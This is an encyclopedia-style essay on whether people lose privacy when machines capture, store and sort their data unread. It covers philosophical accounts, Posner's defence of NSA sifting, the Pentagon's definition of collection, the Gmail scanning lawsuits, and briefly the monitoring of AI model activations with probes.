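# Privacy loss from data that machines store and process and no human reads

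## What it means to lose privacy, and who could lose it

Informational privacy concerns what other people know, or can find out, about a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* traces the modern debate to an 1890 article by two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who argued for a right "to be let alone" at a time when newspapers and photography had begun to expose private life. Reporters and photographers see the material they collect, but governments and companies now store and sort far more than their staff could look at. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that the American and British signals intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, were collecting internet and phone data in bulk, most of which no analyst opened. Philosophers, courts and officials disagree about whether people lose privacy when machines handle their information and no human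 reads it.

In a hypothetical case, a woman emails her brother about the result of a medical test, and an intelligence agency's system copies the message in transit. A server stores the copy for a year, during which software checks it against a list of search terms and finds no match. An automatic routine then deletes it. Nobody at the agency sees the copy, and the woman never learns it existed. What, if anything, did she lose?

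In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, the philosopher Lauritz Munch says many philosophers think that someone has privacy about a fact, with respect to a particular person, exactly when that person neither knows the fact nor rationally believes it. Her brother has read the email and now knows the test result, so by this definition she has lost privacy about it with respect to him. That leaves open whether she has also lost it with respect to the agency.

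### From capture to reading

Four things can happen to a message like this one. Capture makes a copy or record that the correspondents did not ask for. Storage keeps the copy, so someone could open it later. In automated sorting, software compares the copy with a list, scores it or puts it in a category. In human reading, a person looks at the content and takes it in.

Real systems combine these steps in different ways. A roadside camera can check a number plate against a police list and discard the image within a second, so it captures and sorts data but stores almost nothing. An archive that nobody searches involves only capture and storage. If a filter flags one stored email in a million and an analyst opens it, that email has gone through all four steps and the others through three.

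Software that sorts messages can reveal some of their contents to people who never read them. Suppose the software had found a match and sent an analyst a notice with the woman's address and the medical term that triggered it. He would have learned something about her from her email without reading it, and a count of opened messages would not include this.

In *The New Intrusion*, the legal scholar Bambauer (2012) instead groups privacy regulations by four stages of information flow: observation, capture (the creation of a record), dissemination and use. The woman's email is hard to place in these stages because the agency's system created a record without any person observing anything, and the software's check could count as either observation by a machine or use of the record. Treating automated sorting as a separate step leaves open whether it is observation or use.

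### Losing privacy and suffering a wrong

A person suffers a privacy loss when she has less privacy than before, whether or not anyone did wrong. Someone violates her right to privacy when he wrongs her with regard to her privacy. The two often occur together, as when a thief reads a stolen letter, but either can occur alone.

In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish (2018) imagines a couple talking at home. A passer-by who overhears them through an open window diminishes their privacy but does nothing wrong, since he did not mean to listen and could not help hearing. A spy who picks up the conversation through closed windows with a laser microphone violates their privacy. Both may hear the same words, and Macnish attributes the difference to the spy's intention.

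Munch describes the opposite case, in which a man hides a camera in someone else's house but never looks at the footage. If privacy depends on what others know, the resident has lost none. Most people would still say that the man violated the resident's right to privacy, and Munch agrees, because he thinks installing the camera is already a step in trying to find something out. A reply, *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, rejects that explanation. It argues that other rights can also be violated without harming the interests behind them, so this is not special to privacy.

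In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, the philosopher Menges (2020) instead stipulates that the right to privacy is the right to be in the state of having privacy, and admits that this is controversial. The choice matters for the woman's email. If Munch is right about the camera, the agency may have violated her right to privacy without taking any privacy from her. Someone who ties the right closely to the state must first show that she lost privacy, or else describe the agency's wrong as something other than a violation of that right.

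Terms vary across the literature. Macnish often writes "violation" when the question is whether any loss occurred. Asgarinia (2023), in *Convergence of the source control and actual access accounts of privacy*, writes of "loss or diminution" to leave aside whether anyone did wrong. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000) draws a further distinction, listing respect for private life and the protection of personal data as separate rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. So whether an organisation follows data protection rules does not settle whether it has caused a privacy loss.

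### Access and control

On the access account, a person loses privacy if and only if someone actually accesses information about her. Macnish defends this view with the example of a diary that its owner leaves in a café and a stranger finds but doesn't open. In *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, Munch and Mainz (2023) count two ways of accessing information: forming a well-founded belief about someone's personal matters, or perceiving them, even if no belief follows. Nobody at the agency did either with the woman's email, so on the access account she lost no privacy when the system copied it or while the copy sat on the server. It is less clear whether the scan took away any of her privacy, because Macnish's 2018 article assumed that whoever gets access is human and left automated systems as an open question. He wrote that if a machine's access also counts, there was a violation for all the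 data that the agencies' software searched. He has since added a requirement that whoever gets the information can understand it, and Asgarinia treats this requirement as part of his account.

On the control account, people lose privacy when they lose a kind of control over information about themselves. In the usual version, that control is effective choice, and a person has privacy as long as she can decide whether others learn the information. The woman lost that choice when the system copied her message, because from then on she could not stop an analyst from opening it. She had therefore lost privacy before any software scanned the message, and the deletion a year later ended her exposure but did not undo it. Menges defends a different version, source control, which a person has when, if the information flows to anyone, it flows because she let it. Nothing flowed to anyone at the agency,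 so in his version she kept her privacy. He thinks an agency can gain power over citizens by having machines analyze stored data, but he treats that as a separate complaint.

The accounts also differ about when the woman loses privacy. If an analyst had opened the email on the two-hundredth day, defenders of the access account would say she lost privacy that day. Menges would agree, but his reason would be that she had not let the information go. Anyone who understands control as effective choice would say she lost privacy on the first day, even if the analyst had never opened the email.

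Both accounts apply only to information that is private to begin with. Macnish points out that he loses no privacy when a stranger sees that he wears glasses. A medical result is a safe example because almost everyone considers it private, but it is less certain that the mere fact that the woman emailed her brother is private.

### Being watched without knowing it

A person who is secretly watched loses privacy without noticing, so the fact that the woman never noticed anything doesn't settle whether she lost privacy. Menges discusses a version of the café story in which the stranger reads the diary and its owner never finds out. The owner has lost privacy on the access account and on both versions of the control account, which differ only about when and why.

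An essay in the magazine The Point illustrates the same idea with a bored hacker who watches every keystroke on someone's computer. She sees his bad drafts and strange searches, but does nothing with them and has no observable effect on his life. The essay treats this as a clear violation of his privacy, then asks what the harm could be. If a program recorded the keystrokes instead and later deleted them, the victim would be just as ignorant. His ignorance therefore can't be what separates the two cases, and the difference is that no person saw the drafts when the program recorded them.

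Losing privacy is distinct from suffering practical harm as a result. The American judge Richard Posner, in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, distinguishes a person's pure interest in concealing information from an instrumental interest, which rests on the fear that someone will use the information against her. Most people, he observes, are embarrassed to be seen naked by strangers even if it has no practical consequences. Someone who reads a person's information unnoticed may never use it against her, but still sees what she wanted to hide.

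Whether someone has lost privacy is a separate question from whether they have been wronged. Tony Doyle, in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009), argues that covert watching is not wrong if nobody discovers or publicises it, though he concedes that the intuition against his view is hard to dispel. Someone can accept his argument and still think that the person being watched has less privacy than she supposes.

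Not knowing about an invasion of privacy does matter in court. Dorf on Law's *Do Unheard Invasions of Privacy Make A Sound?* (2011) discusses an American lawsuit over government surveillance that failed because the plaintiffs could not find out whom the government was monitoring, and so could not prove a personal stake. The post concludes that people can suffer an invasion of privacy without knowing about it, but must know about it to sue. The woman with the email would also have to find out about the invasion before she could sue.

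A person may also be wrongly convinced that someone has read her messages, and may write more guardedly as a result. Macnish accepts that such beliefs do real harm, but on his account, whether she has lost privacy still depends on what the other party did.

### Two subjects when someone monitors an AI model

Only one person might lose privacy in the case of the woman's email. When a company monitors an AI model, the human user whose words are in the input might lose privacy, and possibly the model itself could too.

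A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a large neural network that converts text into numbers and processes them in many successive layers before it produces a reply. The intermediate results, which are lists of numbers, are called activations. A company can discard them once the reply is finished or keep a record of them, called an activation log.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs a score for one property. Engineers usually train it on activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, adjusting the probe until its scores separate the two groups. A company might use one probe to estimate whether a conversation is about making a weapon, and another to estimate whether the model's answer conflicts with information the model has.

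The four steps also apply here. Copying activations out of the running model is capture, keeping them in a log is storage, and running a probe on them is sorting. Human reading begins when an engineer looks at a probe's score, a flagged conversation or the activations themselves.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is thinking of leaving his wife. The model computes its activations from his words, so the activations may carry information about him, and a probe could score them for signs of distress. His position is close to that of the woman with the email, except that he chose to send his words to the company to get a reply. He may not have chosen to let the company keep and score them. A probe for false answers may run on the same activations, but its score is about the model.

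The model can lose something that matters only if it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A child is a moral patient, and most people would say the same of a dog. Someone who breaks into a filing cabinet may wrong the people whose papers are inside, but he cannot wrong the cabinet, because it is not a moral patient. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether any AI system is one. If none is, the only privacy at stake in an activation log is that of users and the people they write about.

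Even a moral patient need not have privacy to lose. Philosophers have started to ask whether beings other than humans have privacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the privacy of animals among its contemporary debates. On the access account, a model would lose privacy only if it had private states and someone got at them. The control account requires more, because the model would have to be capable of being the right kind of source of an information flow. Menges offers two sketches of what that takes. In one, the person wants the information to flow and also wants to have that want. In the other, she lets it flow intentionally and voluntarily, and understands what is at issue. A model might conceivably be able to suffer, and so be a moral patient, yet have no wishes about who sees its activations. On either sketch, it would then have no control of this kind for an engineer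 to take away.

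## Posner's argument that computer sifting invades no privacy

In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he had ordered the NSA to listen in on communications between the United States and other countries, and on some domestic ones, without court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required a warrant to intercept the calls of American citizens and permanent residents, which the government could get only if it already had grounds to think the person was a foreign spy or a terrorist. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, records how supporters defended the programme. Edwin Meese, a former attorney general, said it was "just surveillance" and not eavesdropping. Charles Fried, a former solicitor general, asked whether "impersonal, computerized screening" truly violated anyone's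 privacy.

On 21 December the Washington Post published Posner's article *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, which called for much wider intelligence gathering inside the United States. In *Posner forgets himself*, the sociologist Kieran Healy quotes the article's central claim, that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Posner explained that there is too much data for people to read, so computers first search it for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. He repeated the argument in The New Republic the following month and restated the view in his 2008 article.

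### The steps of the argument

Posner's reasoning has four steps:

1. Only a sentient being can invade privacy.
2. A computer is not a sentient being.
3. So a computer that collects and sifts data does not invade privacy.
4. Sifting also protects privacy, because it keeps most private data from being read by intelligence officers.

Posner's argument that computers don't invade privacy because they are not sentient depends on an unstated assumption that only sentient beings can invade privacy. One reason to accept this assumption is that information can't expose anybody until someone understands it. *From Public Data to Private Information* (2025) contrasts a computer network with a Morse telegraph, whose operators encoded and decoded each message by hand and normally understood it as they did so. A computer passes the same message along without understanding any of it, and privacy becomes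 an issue only when people are involved. *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?* similarly says that the violation occurs when a living human being becomes aware of the information.

Posner's account of privacy fits his claim that computer sifting does not invade it. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* he takes the relevant meaning of privacy to be secrecy, and imagines a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country saw secretly taken nude photographs of her before they were destroyed. In his view, the stranger invaded her privacy by seeing the photographs, even though this did her no practical harm.

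Heather Mac Donald, a writer at the Manhattan Institute, made a similar argument in City Journal shortly before a Senate hearing on the programme in early 2006. She wrote that computers cannot violate your privacy "because they don't know that you exist". A computer that scans conversations for code words, she argued, is no more aware of their meaning than a pocket calculator is of its owner's income when he works out his taxes. She conceded that the programme had probably broken FISA, and argued that the law should therefore change. In her view, the government should have to show probable cause only when officials order a follow-up investigation of something the computer has selected.

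Mac Donald's version replaces Posner's point about sentience with one about knowledge, which is easier to defend because a dog is sentient but could learn nothing from the email about the medical test. Macnish's later refinement also replaces sentience, but with understanding.

### What Posner concedes about hits

The argument covers only data that software scans but does not flag. Flagged items go to an intelligence officer, and Posner does not claim that the officer's reading leaves privacy intact. In his New Republic article, quoted at length in Young's *Richard Posner on warrantless surveillance* (2006), he accepts that intercepting calls harms liberty and privacy, and that nobody wants strangers eavesdropping on personal conversations. He also accepts that FISA would limit an officer who wanted to examine a conversation the program had flagged.

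Posner thought the law should let the officer look anyway. He argued that most people mainly fear what the government might do with the information. He therefore proposed to permit surveillance to detect terrorism but forbid any use of the results except to protect national security. Under this rule, if officers discovered that an American was evading income tax, the government could not prosecute him or sue him for the money. Posner admitted that no such rule existed.

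Daniel Solove, a law professor, doubted that the limit to national security would hold. In a reply on his blog, TeachPrivacy, he asked what separates national security from ordinary crime, and noted that some people had counted drug trafficking as a national security matter. Posner later gave privacy less weight. According to Reason's *Richard Posner*, he said that Congress should give the NSA "carte blanche" and that it would be fine for the agency to "vacuum" up everything on the world's networks.

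### The people who run the program

Healy agrees that computers are not sentient and cannot do anything by themselves, but he thinks this counts against Posner. People design the data-mining procedures, decide what has intelligence value, and work in organisations that tend to use such tools as much as they can. The fact that a computer is not sentient does not excuse the people who use it.

As Healy's reply shows, Posner's claim that only a sentient being can invade privacy is ambiguous. It may mean only that a sentient being must be responsible for the invasion. That is plausible, but it does not clear the NSA, whose staff wrote the search terms and started the program. To reach his conclusion, Posner has to mean that privacy is invaded only when a sentient being takes in the information. That is close to the access account, which anyone who understands privacy as effective choice will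 reject, and the fact that computers are not sentient cannot settle that disagreement.

Posner still has a good answer to Healy. An official who chooses a search term gains power over which messages the search returns, but he learns nothing about the messages that do not match. If privacy is secrecy, the senders of those messages have lost no privacy to him.

The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* tries to close this gap with the law of agency, which holds employers responsible for what their employees know and do. The article proposes that courts treat monitoring programs as legal agents, so that whatever a program "knows" counts as known by the company or government that runs it. On this view, a program knows something if it can use the information, just as a person shows that he knows a safe's combination by opening it. According to the article, the defence that no human read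 anything dates back to 1995, when federal prosecutors searching for a hacker had software scan the email on Harvard's network and a US attorney said this violated nobody's privacy.

The proposal would make it harder for organisations to escape liability. But a court can attribute knowledge to a company even if no one there has learned anything, and Posner could accept the legal rule while denying that a secret had been revealed. The article itself grants that data is not a problem when it merely sits on a company's hard drive and only a machine reads it, and objects instead to what programs go on to do.

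Solove saw a conflict between Posner's 2005 article and Posner's 2004 judgment in a case about hospital records. Posner held in that case that reading a patient's record would invade her privacy even if nobody could work out who she was, and Solove found it hard to see how the same judge could think that collecting everyone's messages invades no privacy. The two positions are compatible because people would have read the hospital records, even without knowing whose they were, much as the stranger abroad looked at photographs of a woman he would never meet. The article concerns messages that nobody reads, though names may be attached to them.

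### Machines that do not understand

Müller argues, against Posner's side, that data mining breaches privacy whether or not the analysing machine understands the data. If the machine understands the data, it breaches privacy just as a human reader would. If it does not, a human has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches privacy.

In 2007, Müller could say that almost everyone agreed that computers did not understand anything, so his argument depended on the second possibility, that a person would look at the data. He cites specialists in data mining, including a supporter of it, who held that a pattern found by software should not by itself trigger a decision or a police action. An investigator therefore has to look at the data for the search to serve any purpose. Müller adds that a statistical match is too weak to give the investigator legal grounds for looking.

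This is a serious problem for Posner's defence of the whole programme, since it is useful only if officers read the hits. It is a smaller problem for his claim about sifting, because a person has to finish the analysis only of the messages that the software flags. Müller concludes that data mining for security purposes "always constitutes a breach of privacy", but his argument establishes a breach only for the people whose data someone examines, which excludes the woman whose email matched no search term.

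### Whether sifting protects privacy

Posner's claim that sifting protects privacy holds only if officers would otherwise have read the messages that software discards. There are too many messages for officers to read them all. According to Müller, the NSA's director expected the world to spend more than 180 billion minutes on international phone calls in 2002. Müller also recalls that the East German secret police, who employed people to steam open letters and read them, checked all the mail arriving from the West but could not get through all the outgoing mail. Without computers an agency would leave most messages alone, so automated sifting makes it worthwhile to capture them.

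Computer sifting can also increase the number of innocent people whose messages someone reads. Terrorists are rare, and an agency anxious not to miss one has to set its filter loosely. If a filter wrongly flagged one innocent message in 10,000, it would send about 100,000 innocent messages out of a billion to human readers. Posner himself wrote that at least 99 in 100 of the leads that the NSA's interceptions gave the FBI went nowhere.

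Privacy International's *Computers vs Humans* adds figures from leaked NSA training material. The automated stages produced between 50 and 10,000 leads, such as email addresses or Skype accounts, for an analyst to consider. About 5 per cent were of definite interest, 20 per cent were definitely irrelevant, and the relevance of the rest was uncertain. The campaign group treats most of this material as the private life of ordinary citizens, but the figures don't establish that, because the uncertain leads could prove relevant or irrelevant. Even so, analysts learned something from the lists about people whose messages they had not opened.

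Posner could reply that none of this makes the sifting an invasion, because officers read fewer messages from any given captured set when a computer filters it first. That is true, and it is a reason to prefer filtering to reading everything, but it doesn't settle whether the agency should have captured the messages at all.

### Consequences and the power to look

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues in *Computers vs. Humans* (2012) that it matters little whether the observer is a person or a machine, because people care about privacy to the degree that losing it has consequences for them. He quotes Mac Donald's defence of a proposed system for screening airline passengers, in which she said that nobody has "investigated" a passenger if the computer does not flag him. Müller writes that the system would have sorted passengers into green, yellow and red, with extra scrutiny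 for yellow and a call to the police for red. A passenger marked yellow could be searched because of a score that no official had worked out or checked.

Posner can account for this with his distinction between pure and instrumental interests in concealment. The passenger's grievance is instrumental, because someone has used information against him. It would be as strong if the computer had confused him with another man and held no true information about him. Healy's main worry is similar. He expects large agencies to make mistakes that wreck ordinary people's lives, and he points to an immigrant whom Posner had recently saved from being "ground to bits in the bureaucratic mill". These are good reasons to restrict automated sorting, but they do not show that anyone lost privacy when the software ran.

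In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier makes an objection that applies even when the software takes no action. Defenders of automated scanning have compared it to being seen naked by a dog. Schneier replies that a computer, unlike a dog, can store the details and alert a person. Thieves may break in, the organisation may find new uses for the data, or the FBI may demand it. Whether or not anyone looks, he writes, "the very fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance".

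Solove makes the same point with a more extreme example, arguing that if Posner is right, the government could put cameras in every home as long as only computers received the pictures. Posner's best answer is that a risk of exposure differs from exposure. A household has good reason to object to an unwatched camera, and a legislature has good reason to forbid it, because someone may watch later. But on his view the household loses its privacy only when someone does watch.

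That answer depends heavily on safeguards against looking, and Posner's were weak. He relied on leaks and a competitive press, writing that American government had "become a sieve". Healy points out that the warrantless programme stayed secret for several years, and that the press held the story back for another year after learning of it, at the president's request. Young notes that staff may also look for their own amusement, as bored operators of English street cameras did when they watched couples in parked cars. A ban on using the information in court would not prevent this kind of looking.

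### Changes in behaviour

Solove also accuses Posner of ignoring chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for such an effect by counting monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the disclosures and fell to about 2.2 million within two months. Penney could not tell from the counts why any individual stayed away, and some of the fall may reflect fading interest after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. The timing still suggests that many people had become wary of reading about terrorism.

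The NSA had been collecting internet data for years before the public heard about it in June 2013. If fear of surveillance caused the fall, it did so whether or not any analyst ever looked at a record of someone reading Wikipedia, and a false report might have had the same effect. Surveillance that stays secret chills nobody, even if an officer reads every word. So chilling effects do not show whether people have lost privacy in Posner's sense, though they are a real harm of a programme that people know or suspect exists. The ban Posner proposes on other uses of the data would calm these fears only if people trusted the government to obey it.

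### When the Pentagon counted data as "collected"

Official rules made a distinction similar to Posner's long before 2005. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) regulated what the military's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could do with information about American citizens, permanent residents and certain organisations. Information counted as "collected" only when it was "received for use by an employee of a DoD intelligence component" as part of his job. Data acquired electronically counted as collected "only when it has been processed into intelligible form".

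The two parts of this definition are not fully consistent. Software can turn an intercepted signal into readable text without any employee seeing it, so the rule for electronic data might not require a human reader. Military intelligence guidance published by The Intercept (2014) described collection more narrowly, as "gathering, plus" an employee's act that shows an intent to use or keep the information.

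This wording became controversial in 2013. At a Senate hearing that March, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered "no." After Snowden's disclosures showed that the NSA held such data, Clapper compared its data to a library where most books stay on the shelves and officials open only a few. Schneier connects both statements to the 1982 definition and replies that a man with thousands of books in his house has collected them, no matter how few he has read.

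The definition supports Posner's argument less than it may appear to, because it fixed when certain legal duties began, and a government can start those duties at any point without taking a view on when people lose privacy. The Department of Defense moved that point in 2016. Lawfare explains that under the revised manual, collection occurs "upon receipt", and the agency must then promptly evaluate the information to decide how long it may keep it. According to a statement carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the change was meant to apply the protections for Americans' information clearly and consistently, including the deadlines for deleting it.

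## Gmail's scanning of email for advertising

Google launched Gmail, its free email service, on 1 April 2004 and paid for it with advertisements. Software scanned the text of messages and displayed matching advertisements beside them when the user opened them. Within a week, 31 privacy and civil liberties groups asked Google to suspend the service. They argued that scanning private mail for advertising betrayed the trust people place in whoever carries their messages. They also thought a computer could be at least as invasive as a human reader, because it can store and connect far more information than a person can.

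Google defended Gmail's scanning with the same argument that Posner would make for the NSA a year later. According to *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2014), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Google told users on a help page linked from the sign-up form that "no humans read your email in order to target advertisements or related information". The promise covered only advertising. On another help page, Google said its staff might open messages to provide technical support at a user's request, to comply with the law, or to protect someone's rights or safety.

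Gmail is a clearer test than the NSA's programme of whether automated sorting by itself reduces privacy. The NSA copied messages that nobody had asked it to handle, whereas Gmail users wanted Google to receive and store their mail. Any privacy they lost to the advertising system therefore came from what the software did with messages Google already held.

### What the software did with a message

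Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from class actions that ended before trial, so much of it is allegation. Some dates and technical details are also redacted in the published rulings.

According to the plaintiffs, Google's servers at first searched each message a Gmail user received for keywords and extracted concepts from it, used these to choose an advertisement, and stored data about the message's content in a profile of the user. In 2010 Google began to send incoming mail through a component called Content Onebox, which worked out what a message was about and attached notes to it, even if the user would not see a personalised advertisement. A later complaint, described in *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016), also alleges that a process called Nemo calculated how to earn the most from the extracted data.

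The plaintiffs also alleged that Google eventually separated profiling from advertising, and so profiled people who saw no advertisements. These included students whose universities required them to use Google's email service.

### One advertisement or a lasting profile

Google described to its users two ways of choosing an advertisement. In a 2010 blog post, it said that a hotel confirmation for Chicago might bring up advertisements for flights there. Software can make that match from a single message and store nothing. Another page gave the example of a user who has recently received many messages about photography and sees an offer from a local camera shop. To make that match, the system must either store information from the earlier messages or scan them again.

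Suppose the brother who received the email about the medical test uses Gmail. Google might only show an advertisement for a clinic beside the message while he has it open, or it might keep records that link him to the illness long after he has deleted the email. The Matera complaint alleged that Google kept its profiles indefinitely.

On the access account, he loses no privacy in either version as long as no person sees the result. A profile only makes a later loss more likely, because an employee, a thief or an investigator with a court order could read it.

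The profile matters more to someone who understands privacy as effective choice. By using Gmail, the brother had already put his messages where Google's staff could open them, and a match that the software immediately discards gives them nothing more to open. A profile is a new record that he did not write and may be unable to delete. It may also contain conclusions that appear in none of his messages, so he loses control of more information than he handed over. Menges would disagree, because on his account nothing has yet flowed to anyone against the brother's will.

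Munch's inquiry account gives a different reason to care about the profile. Someone who builds a profile is trying to find out what a person is like, so the company might violate the brother's right to privacy even if nobody reads the result. A single match is harder to describe this way, since its purpose is to find a suitable advertisement.

But even a momentary match can reveal something to a person. A colleague who glances at the brother's screen may guess why the clinic's advertisement is there. If the clinic had asked Google to show the advertisement only beside messages about one illness, it could infer something about everyone who clicked. On the access account, these are ordinary losses of privacy that don't require a stored profile.

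### Warshak and the scan for viruses

American courts considered email scanning before they ruled on Gmail's advertisements. In a fraud investigation, federal agents had obtained Steven Warshak's emails from his service providers without a warrant. The government argued that customers could hardly expect privacy in their email when providers already screened it. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2007. *Computer Processing and the Law* (Bellovin, 2009) quotes the court's remark that a computer checking huge numbers of emails for viruses or pornographic material "does not invade an individual's content-based privacy interest" in them.

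The remark is close to Posner's view, but it helped Warshak, the person under investigation. If a provider's virus scan had counted as reading, the government could have argued that he had already exposed his messages to someone else.

Bellovin contrasts the remark with *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court held that callers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. The court compared automatic switching equipment with the human operators who once connected calls, and saw no reason to decide differently because the telephone company had automated the work. Conversely, Bellovin asks whether the government could use people instead of software to filter messages if a warrant does not allow it to inspect their content. Anyone who feels that it could not must think that automation makes some difference.

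In 2008, the full appeals court set aside the 2007 ruling because it thought the dispute was not ready for a decision. In 2010, in Warshak's appeal against his criminal conviction, the court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of emails from a provider. It still allowed the evidence against him, because the agents had relied in good faith on a statute.

### The Gmail litigation of 2013

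In 2013, seven lawsuits over Gmail, the earliest filed in 2010, were consolidated before Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Wiretap Act, whose definition of interception, the "acquisition of the contents" of a communication by means of a device, does not mention a human listener.

In public, Google still maintained that it did not open and read people's email because the process was fully automated, according to the Associated Press' *Judge tosses class-action push for Google suit* (2014). In court, it argued that its scanning fell within the Act's exception for equipment that a provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business", and that everyone involved had consented.

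In *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), Koh rejected both arguments at that stage of the case. She held that the exception covers only interception that helps transmit a message or is incidental to its transmission, which excludes profiling and targeted advertising. Google had cited a Senate report that said providers may monitor messages to route and manage them, because this does "not involve humans listening in on voice conversations". Koh read the report as protecting the monitoring a service needs to work, and refused to extend that protection to every scan that might benefit a provider's business.

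Koh found that Google's terms mentioned filtering in a passage about objectionable material, and that users who agreed to this had not agreed to be profiled for advertising. Other judges of the same court disagreed about the business exception. Paul Grewal thought it covered a provider's customary practices, while Phyllis Hamilton followed Koh in a case about Facebook messages.

Koh had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. In March 2014 she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because the court would have to examine separately whether each person had consented. The remaining plaintiffs settled individually, and the litigation ended that July.

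### Matera and the end of scanning for advertisements

Daniel Matera, a San Francisco resident who had never had a Gmail account, sued Google in September 2015 on behalf of others like him. In August 2016 Koh again refused to dismiss the claims. She had new evidence that email did not depend on the scan, because Google had stopped scanning messages for advertising in its education service in April 2014 and the service still worked. Google replied that targeted advertising paid for Gmail, but Koh would not accept at that stage that this made the scanning part of providing email.

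Google also argued that Matera had suffered no concrete injury. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, it said, for example, that he had not alleged that the scanning disclosed his confidential information to third parties. Koh held in her September 2016 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* that unauthorised interception and scanning was injury enough. She compared it with opening someone's private mail or tapping a telephone, which American courts had long treated as invasions of privacy. In her 2013 order, she had quoted a California appeals court's view that a man invaded others' privacy "at the moment he began making his secret recording", whatever he did with it afterwards.

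These rulings are hard to reconcile with the access account, but they do not refute it. A legislature can forbid interception to prevent later losses of privacy, and courts can then award damages for the interception alone. Koh treated a broader privacy claim differently in a parallel case against Yahoo. She dismissed the claim, brought under the privacy clause of California's constitution, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the intercepted emails contained anything confidential.

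In June 2017 Google announced that later that year it would stop scanning messages in its free service to personalise advertisements. It settled with Matera in July. According to Bucher (2017), Google agreed to remove certain scanning processes or ensure that it did not use them for advertising, and the people Matera represented received no money. Mealey's *Google Email-Scanning Class Action Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2018) reports that Koh approved the settlement on 9 February 2018. No court had made a final ruling on whether software that scans an email intercepts or reads it.

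### Senders who never agreed

Matera had a stronger case than a Gmail user because he had not accepted any of Google's terms. Google had argued in the earlier litigation that all email users understand that providers process email automatically, and therefore consent to it. Koh replied that this theory would "eviscerate the rule against interception". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog welcomed her refusal to make people accept intrusions on their privacy as a condition of sending email.

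Senders also could not reliably avoid Google, because it ran email for universities and internet providers, whose users had addresses under the institution's own name. Someone who avoided writing to Gmail addresses might still send messages through Google's software without knowing it.

A sender gives up some control over a message by sending it. The recipient could show an email to a friend or have an assistant open his mail. The federal Wiretap Act reflects this by accepting either party's consent, so a Gmail user who agreed to clear enough terms could make it lawful for Google to scan his correspondents' messages. California's law requires consent from both parties. The stricter rule fits better with the idea that privacy is effective choice, because the sender chose the recipient but had no say over the recipient's email provider.

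### Why few people object to the spam filter

A spam filter also processes the words of every incoming message, and senders don't agree to that either. Google told Koh that her narrow reading of the law would make basic features such as spam control impossible. She answered that some of these features may be instrumental to providing email, and that a provider can ask for consent to the rest.

The two scans also differ in whom they benefit. The spam filter saves the recipient from sorting out spam himself, much as his assistant would, while the advertising scan benefits Google and its advertisers. This difference is a good reason to require consent for the advertising scan, because it bears on whether Google wrongs people. But it does not show that people lose more privacy when software scans their email to choose ads than when it filters spam.

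A scan's effect on privacy may depend on what data it leaves behind. A spam filter only has to classify a message, while an advertising system may build a profile of the person. But either system could be designed differently. A spam filter that kept a detailed history of everyone's correspondence would be as worrying as an advertising profile, and a program that chose one advertisement and kept no record of the message would store less than that filter.

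Under its first proposed settlement with Matera, Google would have scanned messages in transit for spam and malware, then used the results for advertising after delivery. EPIC's *Google Settles Wiretapping Suit, Shifts Scanning of Gmail Messages to Servers* (2016) pointed out that scanning on Google's servers would continue. Koh rejected the proposal in March 2017. *Judge Denies Google's Proposed Settlement in Email Scanning Lawsuit* (Vijayan, 2017) reports that she found the notice to the public unclear and said nobody had shown that a dual-purpose scan would comply with the law.

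The timing of the scan mattered legally because the Wiretap Act protects messages in transit, but it matters much less to privacy, since the words are just as private a second after delivery. If automated processing of private words is enough for a privacy loss, then the spam filter causes one too, though that loss could still be worth accepting. An objection to the advertising scan alone has to rest on its purpose, the lack of consent or the record it leaves.

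### Gemini in Gmail

Google has since built its Gemini AI models into Gmail, where they can summarise long exchanges, draft replies and answer questions about a mailbox. The results go to the mailbox's owner, who usually has access to the messages already but can still be surprised by the results. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool to Track Users' Private Communications* describes a subscriber whose Gemini results mentioned one of his character flaws and his first crush at elementary school. Google has said it does not use such data to train its general AI models without permission.

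Features like this weaken the distinction between a momentary match and a lasting profile. A system that can analyze years of messages on request can produce a profile in seconds, so a company that stores the mailbox has little need to store a profile too.

In November 2025 Thomas Thele filed a proposed class action over these features, alleging that Google had secretly turned on Gemini for all users of Gmail and its chat and video services, according to *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After 'Secretly' Turning On Gemini AI*. Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC* reports that Google replied in January 2026 that the plaintiffs did not allege that anything had accessed their data.

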